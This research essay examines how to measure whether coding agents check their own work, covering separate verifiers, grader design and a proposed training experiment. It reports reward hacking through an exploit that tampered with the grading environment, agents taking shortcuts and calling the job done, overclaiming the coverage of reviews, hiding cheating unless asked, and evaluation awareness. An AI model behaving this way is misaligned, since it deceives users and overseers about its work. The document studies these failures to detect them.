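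The two programs used the same list of status codes for objects no longer in orbit, and both treated every other code as "still in orbit". But in one catalogue, a code records how a phase of a flight ended. The Gemini 8 capsule docked with another craft and later landed, so one catalogue listed it as "docked" and the other as "landed", and the programs counted a disagreement. A first correction, made after reading the catalogue's documentation, gave 261, which was also wrong.

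Rovai then showed the original count to three language models and asked each for an independent second check. Of the 75 checks they wrote, 72 repeated the error. Even when the models were given the catalogue's own definitions, 29 of 30 checks gave the wrong count. These results cover one pipeline and one kind of error, but they show that using a different method does not protect against error when both methods start from the same definition.

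Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written in three languages by agents using models from several companies. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

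Most of the shared failures came from the step where the program decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary when the points lie almost in a line.

Disagreement between programs was still useful. When three programs voted, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. One bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Disagreement also helped the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which had based its reference solutions and grader on the same function. That function contained a physics error, which the developers discovered only because three agents, working separately, all disagreed with the supposed answer.

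### A new conversation or a different model

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier improves on the tests written by the agent that built the software. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services (one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans) and its own tests for them. A verifier using the same model in a new conversation wrote tests from the specification before seeing any code. It then read the code and added more tests, partly by looking for small planted changes that its earlier tests had missed.

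The researchers put 46 faults, one at a time, into correct versions of the services and ran each set of tests on the faulty versions. They had registered their two main hypotheses in advance, and they repeated the whole process five times.

| Author of the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests that were wrong | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | None |
| Same model, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,000 |
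| Same model, specification and code together | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,000 |
| Same model, specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% | 70,000 |

The two-stage verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses). It had no advantage in the equipment-loan service, where both found the same 14 of 15 faults.

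The builder's tests and the two-stage verifier differed on faults in situations the builder had handled correctly but never tested. In the payments service, each payment request carries a label so that sending the request twice doesn't charge the customer twice. The builder correctly tied the label to the user. One planted fault tied it to the login session instead, and another made the same mistake with the markers used to page through results. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the two-stage verifier found them in 6 of 10 chances.

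All the builder's final programs were correct, so the study is evidence only about incomplete testing, not about whether a separate verifier would catch a misreading. The verifier also did a lot of extra work. The builder might have narrowed the gap if it had received the same budget and the same planted changes to find.

Incomplete testing is also common when agents fail. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or tested a stand-in for it, in 75.3% of unsuccessful runs. In one example, an internal routine for merging data passed the agent's test, but the live service still used the old behaviour.

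The verifier from another provider did no better than the builder. It detected 13 of the faults less often than the same-model verifier did, and it detected no fault more often. Only one pair of models was compared, so the result could reflect a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 models solve problems and judge answers. Judging helped most when the solver and the judge came from different model families, and it helped less the more alike they were. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. But these judges only read the answers and could not run tests.

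Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. One review by the original model in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Starting a new session made little difference by itself, which fits poorly with Sion and April's result. An automated rule matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand, so I would not rely much on the exact figures.

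A verifier that uses a different model from the builder will probably notice some different errors, but it also has to be good at finding errors. The evidence is better for having the verifier write its first tests before it sees the builder's code.

### Whether an outside gate recreates the inspection department

Agents that must pass an outside check could start treating quality as someone else's job, as factory workers can when a separate department does the inspecting. The sealed audit and Sion and April's design are both meant to avoid this by letting the agent keep its own tests and limiting what it learns about the outside check.

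In the sealed audit, the agent receives only an accept or reject each round. Sion and April's builder is told which requirement it broke, which input caused the failure and what the program did, but it never receives the test code or a suggested repair. The verifier is not allowed to fix anything, because that would make it a second builder. The builder can dispute a finding that contradicts the specification.

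In the Angular experiment, where Claude stopped delivering its own tests, Ma and colleagues gave agents a result for every test. A bare "reject" doesn't tell the agent what is wrong, so the agent still needs its own tests to find out. This is a good reason to expect a bare verdict to displace less of the agent's own testing, particularly if the agent has few chances to submit. But an agent that can resubmit without limit can use even a one-word verdict as a crude test.

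However, neither experiment shows that agents kept up their checking. Sion and April's builder had finished its tests before any verifier started, and every comparison reused those tests, so the study could not have detected a change. Under the sealed audit, the agents' average self-scores stayed between 0.86 and 1.00, which gives no sign that their tests became more demanding. The audit's design also slightly discourages writing better tests, because a rejection restores the old tests along with the old program, and the agent loses any better test it wrote in that round.

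In Lavy's factory scheme, the auditor rated how well workers inspected their own output. The two gates for agents evaluate only the program, so an agent that checked its work carefully gets the same result as one that wrote a correct program by luck.

The check must also be separate from the agent in practice. Sion and April adapt a standard for critical software and say that the builder should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, and that nobody should reward the verifier for approving the work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official graders relied on the output of tests that they ran in an environment the agent could modify.

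### Agents that write checks for others' work

*Veritas* is a scaffold for agents that write graders for tasks other agents will attempt. The agent writing a grader gets the task and its starting files, but no solution or attempt. The researchers then ran its grader on work of known quality and compared its verdicts with those of the benchmark's official grader, after removing verdicts they had found to be wrong.

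On Terminal-Bench, graders written with *Veritas* rejected 97% of runs in which the agent had done nothing, and 89% of the incomplete or corrupted results that the official tests rejected. But they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official graders tend to make the opposite error, accepting flawed work. For 33 of 146 customer-service tasks, the official grader rejected an empty run but accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a wrong detail.

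GLM-5.2 wrote these graders. When it checked its own candidates on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, it missed 46% of the wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the kinds of wrong work differ, but the model seems to have been lenient with its own work and too strict with work by others.

A separate grader may lack information that the agent it checks has. In an airline task, a customer booked a basic-economy flight and asked to use all the free baggage allowance. An agent working in Claude Code's ordinary scaffold wrote a grader that required zero bags. The agent had not seen the airline's policy, which gave this customer one free bag as a silver member, so its grader rejected a correct booking. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a library of rules for such tasks, it found the relevant rule and its grader accepted the booking. A grader should be kept away from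 the assumptions of the agent it checks, but it still needs the documents that determine what the request means.

A grader also needs evidence that the agent it is checking can't make up. *Veritas* tells the grader to trust a database over a conversation, because an agent can say it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't. In one banking task, an ordinary grader passed a run that had no recorded identity check, because the customer had mentioned a date of birth. The *Veritas* grader looked for the record and rejected the run.

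A gate's mistakes affect the agent's incentive to check as well as the quality of what gets through. With the Terminal-Bench rates, repairing a wrong result raises its chance of acceptance from 11% to 45%. The total variation distance limits this gain of 34 percentage points, which equals one minus the sum of the gate's two error rates. With a perfect gate, the gain would be 100 points, so an agent facing the stricter but less accurate gate has about a third as much to gain from finding and fixing a fault. It also has some reason to spend its effort guessing what the grader will accept.

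Even a few wrong tests can block a correct program if the gate requires every test to pass. Only 0.7% of the tests from Sion and April's two-stage verifier had the wrong expected result. If each of 100 tests has that chance of being wrong, there is a 50% chance that at least one will reject a correct program. In their study, such a gate would have blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs. The original count was 14 because a defect in the researchers' software made many valid tests fail on every program.

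Letting the builder dispute findings helped here. In one run, the builder worked out that the failures came from how the tests were called, said so, and left its program unchanged. No correct program became wrong in response to a bad test.

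## How to measure an agent's ownership of quality

A final grade shows whether an agent's work was acceptable, but not how the agent checked it or whether it described those checks truthfully, so measuring ownership of quality requires other evidence. The table lists at least one suggested measure for each of the four behaviours that make up ownership.

| Behaviour | Measure |
|---|---|
| Chooses suitable checks | Own-check reach: the share of seeded faults that the agent's own tests catch |
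| Acts on the results | The share of errors exposed by its own checks that the agent repairs or, failing that, discloses |
| Reports accurately | Agreement between the hand-off report and the log of the agent's actions |
| Does so whether or not someone else will inspect the work | Displacement: own-check reach without a grader minus reach with one. Also the change in compliance with requirements that the grader does not score |

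Own-check reach and displacement are proposed measures that no published study appears to have used in this form. Researchers have already used versions of the other measures.

### Why pass rates, test counts and coverage fall short

A pass rate reflects skill and luck as well as care, so a strong model that never tests its work can outscore a weak one that tests everything.

Recording whether an agent ran tests adds little to a measure of its ownership of quality. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* had five models work through chains of 20 requests for changes to the same project, then compared 300 submissions that failed hidden tests with 300 that passed. The agents had run tests before 99.7% of the failed submissions and 98.7% of the successful ones. Their last test run had passed before 78% of the failed submissions and 73% of the successful ones. They had also written test files more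 often before failed submissions (21.7%) than before successful ones (10.0%), perhaps because harder requests led them to write more tests.

Running relevant tests doesn't guarantee a correct patch. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined runs in which Qwen3.6-27B's first passing test came from the module or file that held the hidden tests, and 28% of the patches still failed the hidden tests.

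The number of tests is a poor guide to how many faults they catch. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared three coding agents with human developers. On average, the developers wrote 752 tests and Codex wrote 58, but the two sets caught about the same share of seeded faults (56.6% and 54.6%). Claude wrote fewer tests than the developers (503) but caught more of the faults (75.2%).

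Coverage, the share of the code that tests run, has a different weakness, because a test can run a line without checking the line's result. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, coverage did not distinguish the stronger tests from the weaker ones.

### Own-check reach

Ma and colleagues end their Angular study by asking how much of a product's behaviour an agent's self-chosen validation reaches. Own-check reach is one way to measure this.

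Researchers would start with a task that has a fixed public interface, so that the same tests can run on any solution. They would prepare one correct program and a set of faulty versions, then remove any "faulty" version that always behaves like the correct program, since no test could catch it. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) discusses these "equivalent mutants" as a source of ambiguity in this kind of testing.

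After the agent hands over its work, the researchers run its tests on the correct program and set aside any that fail. They then run the remaining tests on each faulty version. Own-check reach is the fraction of faulty versions that fail at least one of these tests. The researchers should also report how many tests they set aside, because a test that rejects correct work is also a problem.

Putting the faults into the agent's own program would be simpler, but that program may already be wrong, and the agent could then get credit for tests that treat its mistake as correct.

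Agents also run many checks at the command line that they never save. Researchers should record these commands and rerun them on the faulty versions, or an agent that tests this way will look careless. Commands that only print a value are harder to score, because someone has to judge whether the agent would have noticed a wrong value.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) report the nearest existing figure in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They seeded 1,962 faults into agents' solutions to 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of the faults. The benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%, and the older tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

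The 68.1% figure is probably too favorable to the agents, because Goel and colleagues used only solutions that had passed the benchmark. It also covers only the tests that agents left in the code. The study did not vary whether a grader was available, so it can't show whether external grading displaces self-verification.

Reach depends heavily on the instructions. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote test suites from detailed specifications. When the researchers replaced these with the developers' own documentation on 30 tasks, the share of seeded faults that one model's tests caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Reach also depends on how hard the faults are to catch. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the original tests caught only 61% of 1,688 seeded faults, and adding tests aimed at the missed ones raised this to 96%. A reach of 60% therefore means little unless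 researchers compare it with the same agent's reach on the same tasks and faults under another condition.

### Displacement

Displacement is that comparison. In the invented example below, researchers seed 40 faults, of which the grader would catch 30.

| Seeded faults | Caught by the agent's tests, no grader | Caught by the agent's tests, grader available |
|---|---|---|
| 30 that the grader catches | 18 | 15 |
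| 10 that the grader misses | 6 | 3 |
| All 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) |

Overall displacement is 15 percentage points. For faults that the grader catches, it is 10 points, which may be a sensible division of labour. For faults that the grader misses, it is 30 points, and nothing else makes up for that loss.

The agent and the grader together catch 33 of the 40 faults, compared with 24 for the agent alone. A company could be right to supply the grader even though the agent then does less checking itself. Researchers should report the two groups of faults separately, because the total doesn't show this difference. Goel and colleagues give a hint of how agents do on the second group. In their study, the agents' tests caught 102 (22.7%) of the faults that the benchmark's tests missed.

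Displacement can also be negative. An agent that sees a grader fail on empty input may write better tests for empty input itself.

### Unscored requirements and repairs

Seeded faults work well for a program's behaviour but poorly for requirements such as a clear error message or a reusable library. For these, researchers can include several requirements in the task that the grader doesn't test, then have the work scored by someone who doesn't know whether the agent had access to a grader. They can then measure how much compliance drops when a grader is available. The library audit in the Angular study is an early example. An agent that misses a requirement in every condition may be unable to meet it.

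To measure repairs, researchers would record whether the agent fixed each error that its own checks exposed, disclosed it or did neither. The repair rate on TerminalBench couldn't distinguish agents that ignored an error from those that tried and failed to fix it.

One way to separate a lack of skill from a lack of ownership is to return the agent to the same point and tell it which test failed. If it can then fix the fault, it had the skill and failed to act on its own evidence. If it still can't, the first failure is weak evidence about ownership, provided the agent admitted the problem in its report. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* supports naming the test. When told only that verification had failed, five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their faulty submissions in one round. For the two models that received further messages, naming the failing tests once helped about as much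 as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

### Comparing the hand-off report with the log

Researchers can check many claims in an agent's hand-off report against a log of the commands it ran, without guessing at its intentions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) uses this method. It gives an agent a small code repository and a one-line instruction. Each repository has a correct course of action, a shortcut that looks finished and a hidden check. In some scenarios the job is only partly done or a test conflicts with the code, and in others the user insists on something that the repository's documentation contradicts.

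Parikh tested 14 configurations: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and eleven models in the OpenCode scaffold. Each configuration ran each of six scenarios three times. A program then used counts and fixed lists of phrases to compare the agent's changes and commands with its messages.

One of the counts covers three kinds of mismatch between what an agent did and what it reported. The agent claims that the tests pass without running any, runs a destructive command without mentioning it, or edits files and then says almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most configurations never did. Because the count combines all three, it doesn't show how often an agent invented a test result. The difference between 5 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

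Another measure is how often an agent took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Most configurations never did this in the 12 runs where it was possible, but Codex and Gemini CLI did it twice.

False claims of having run tests may be too rare to distinguish between current agents. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with a readable log. More detailed claims leave more room for error. An agent may truthfully write "all tests pass" while leaving out that it ran only 3 of 200.

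Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents' claims about how much they had read. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit a billing service's security or to vet mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file had reached the agent. Even by this lenient test, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

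A model judge then compared each incomplete review with the measured coverage. In 52.8% of these reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents helped them cover more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately made thorough review demanding after simpler sets of files had not reliably produced the behaviour.

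The results also show why accurate reporting needs its own measure. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the planted defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete one missed 58.2%. The honest agents found fewer defects, but their users knew to look further.

Simple rules can't check every claim in an open-ended report against the log, so a 2026 rubric for finding overselling in real coding sessions uses a model judge. The judge lists the agent's statements about what it did, what works and what it verified, then looks for evidence in the log. A statement counts as overselling only if the log contradicts it or the agent claims to have confirmed something it never ran or observed. The agent must also have been able to give an accurate account easily, and the statement must be one that would mislead a reasonable user.

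Under this rubric, a caveat excuses only the gap it names. An agent that skipped the tests is not excused by inviting the user to report problems. A false claim still counts if the agent later corrects it, and the judge needs no proof that the agent meant to deceive. For example, an agent that adds a link to a page behind a login, never sees the page, and lists the link under "verified" is mildly overselling its work, even if the link works. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the judge has to search the whole log for something the report should have mentioned.

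People should check a sample of the judge's decisions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the researcher confirmed only 13 of 15 provisional flags for overclaiming, and reversed one decision on a later reading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that model judges tend to treat long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. When a claim is about the state of a database or file, checking that state directly is safer than relying on a judge.

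Ghosh (2026) found in *Truthgate* that agents that had cheated on impossible tasks disclosed it when asked for a final report, but almost never did so unasked. Researchers should therefore give every agent in a comparison the same request for a report. They could also ask each agent to list its tests, as in *SWE Atlas* (2026), where a model judge checks whether the list is faithful.

### An experiment to separate the grader from the training

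The proposed experiment uses three versions of one model. Researchers save the first before outcome-based reinforcement learning and the second after it. They then train the second in self-verification to produce the third, for example by rewarding tests that catch faults.

Each version does the same tasks under three conditions. When the grader is absent, the instructions don't mention any later test. When the grader is announced, the instructions say tests will decide whether the work is accepted, but the agent can't run them. When the grader is runnable, the agent gets the same announcement and can also run the tests while it works. Everything else stays the same, including the tools, the step limit and the request for a report. This gives nine combinations of version and condition.

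| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Absent and announced, same version | Does expecting an inspection change the agent's own checking? |
| Announced and runnable, same version | Does access to the grader change it further? |
| Displacement before and after outcome training | Does outcome training make the agent's checking depend more on the grader? |
| Displacement before and after self-verification training | Does this training reduce that dependence? |
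| Reach with the grader absent, across versions | Does training change how well the agent checks when it has only its own tests? |

The announced condition most resembles the factory's inspection department, and the runnable condition most resembles the Angular experiment. Ma and colleagues suggest also testing intermediate kinds of feedback, such as limiting how often the agent can run the grader or telling it how many tests failed without naming them.

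Announcing acceptance tests could make an agent check less, because it expects someone else to find the faults, or take more care, because someone is watching. The experiment would measure only the net effect. Ghosh found that adding one sentence about a coming review sharply reduced cheating by Claude Sonnet 5.5. That sentence concerned a review of the agent's work or conduct, while the announcement proposed here concerns ordinary acceptance tests, so its wording should not hint at a search for misconduct.

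The third version also needs a control. Any extra training might improve the model, so researchers should give another copy of the second version the same amount of further training with an ordinary outcome reward.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in reach from 60% to 45%. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a convenient approximation for the number of runs per arm, where an arm is one version under one condition:

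runs per arm = 16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size with a two-sided test at the 5% level. In the simplest case, each run either catches one randomly chosen fault or misses it. The squared standard deviation is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in one arm and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 in the other, averaging about 0.244. The formula gives 16 × 0.244 ÷ 0.15² = 173 runs per arm, or about 170 with the more exact constant of 15.7.

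Testing each run against 40 faults gives a more precise score, so fewer runs may be enough. If reach had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between runs, the formula would give 64 runs. But the 40 results from a run are not independent, since they all come from one agent's tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found this kind of clustering in real projects, where the repository and the pull request together accounted for 84% of the variation in whether a test had an oracle.

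Repeating the same tasks causes a similar problem. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On most problems, a model either passed every time or failed every time. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, where 1 would mean identical results. With R runs per task and a correlation of ρ, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 + (R − 1)ρ. For five runs, this is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4. The experiment would then need about 680 runs per arm on 136 tasks, compared with 170 runs on 170 different tasks. The correlation for own-check reach may differ, so a small pilot should measure it first.

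Using the same tasks in every arm largely cancels out differences in difficulty, but it doesn't fully solve the problem if a grader changes the agent's behaviour more on some tasks than on others. For example, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) planned for 92 independent runs per arm, then ran each task 13 times. Even for differences within a task, the factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can calculate intervals that account for related runs by resampling them in whole groups.

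Comparing the displacement of two versions takes even more runs, because the calculation uses four averages instead of two. Detecting a 15-point difference in displacement takes about 340 independent runs per arm, or 3,060 for all nine arms. At Parikh's cost of about $2 for 18 runs, they would cost roughly $340, but Parikh's tasks are tiny, and an agent that works for hours would cost far more. Detecting a 5-point fall in reach would take about 1,500 runs per arm, so a small study that finds no displacement can't rule out a modest amount.

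Detecting rare failures also takes many runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in three independent runs is (1 − p)³. This equals 5% when p is about 63%, so three clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Many of Parikh's configurations had 18 clean runs on the mismatch count, which lowers the limit to about 15%. It takes 59 clean runs to bring it below 5%.

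### Other explanations for a difference

The three versions will differ in capability, and comparing conditions within each version corrects for much of this difference but not all of it. A version that catches only 10% of seeded faults can't drop 15 points, so it could appear to have more ownership than a better version just because its score has less room to fall. Researchers should choose tasks on which every version catches a moderate share of the faults, and report the drop as a proportion as well as in percentage points.

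Instructions in the scaffold can also hide displacement. If the scaffold includes an instruction to write tests, or rejects work the agent hasn't run, the agent may check equally often under every condition without having chosen to. The main experiment should leave such instructions out. Changing the scaffold can also affect the agent's behavior. Parikh found that Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and all six in OpenCode. The mix of tasks should also stay the same, because Banik and colleagues found strong oracles in 18.2% of agents' test changes for new features and 25.6% of those for bug fixes.

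An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested and that larger models are better at it. Training can also change how often a model thinks it is being tested, which could distort a comparison of the three versions. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), the original model, when asked directly, called nearly every episode an evaluation. Fine-tuning sharply lowered that rate, and reinforcement learning then raised it partway back. All the trained versions were also more likely to suspect an evaluation when the prompt said that someone was watching, which could make it hard to separate the effect of announcing a grader from the effect of recognising a test.

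Researchers can ask each agent after its run whether it thought the task was a test, and compare the answers across all nine arms. Reading the agent's reasoning isn't enough, because a model can respond to an evaluation without mentioning it, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses. Own-check reach has an advantage here because researchers apply the seeded faults only after the agent has finished, so the agent never sees them. Contrastive fine-tuning, as used in the o3 experiments, could also give the model a belief about the grader without stating it in the prompt.

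A measure becomes less trustworthy once developers train on it. The third version may have learned to catch the particular kinds of faults its training rewarded, as the agent trained by Mohsin and colleagues partly did. Its evaluation should therefore use new tasks, real mistakes from other systems, and at least one measure not used in its training. Parikh similarly warns that public scenarios may end up in a later model's training data, and recommends adding new ones.

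### Restored ownership or better test-passing

The next table gives invented values of own-check reach, with two possible results for the third version.

| Version | Grader absent | Grader announced | Grader runnable | Displacement, absent to runnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before outcome training | 50% | 49% | 47% | 3 points |
| After outcome training | 60% | 52% | 45% | 15 points |
| After self-verification training, result A | 75% | 67% | 60% | 15 points |
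| After self-verification training, result B | 62% | 61% | 60% | 2 points |

In result A, the agent has learned to write better tests, but its reach still falls by 15 points when it can run the grader. In result B, it has become only slightly better at testing without a grader, but it now tests almost as thoroughly with one. Only result B would be evidence of restored ownership. A study that measured only the runnable condition could not distinguish the two results, because reach is 60% in both.

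A developer might still reasonably prefer result A, because that agent tests at least as well as the other under every condition. But the developer couldn't assume that the agent would keep checking as thoroughly after the company adds another reviewer.

Low displacement alone doesn't show ownership either, since an agent that catches 5% of faults under every condition has no displacement but very little ownership. Ownership would count as restored only if reach were at least as high as before outcome training, especially for faults that the grader misses. The agent would also have to meet unscored requirements about as often with a grader as without one, repair or disclose the errors it finds, and describe its checks accurately. A higher pass rate alone would show only that the agent had become better at passing tests.

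The first version of the model, from before outcome training, is needed to tell whether "restored" is the right word. If that version already had a displacement of 15 points, outcome training didn't cause the problem. The habit might have come from human writing or earlier training, and self-verification training would then be teaching the model something it never had.
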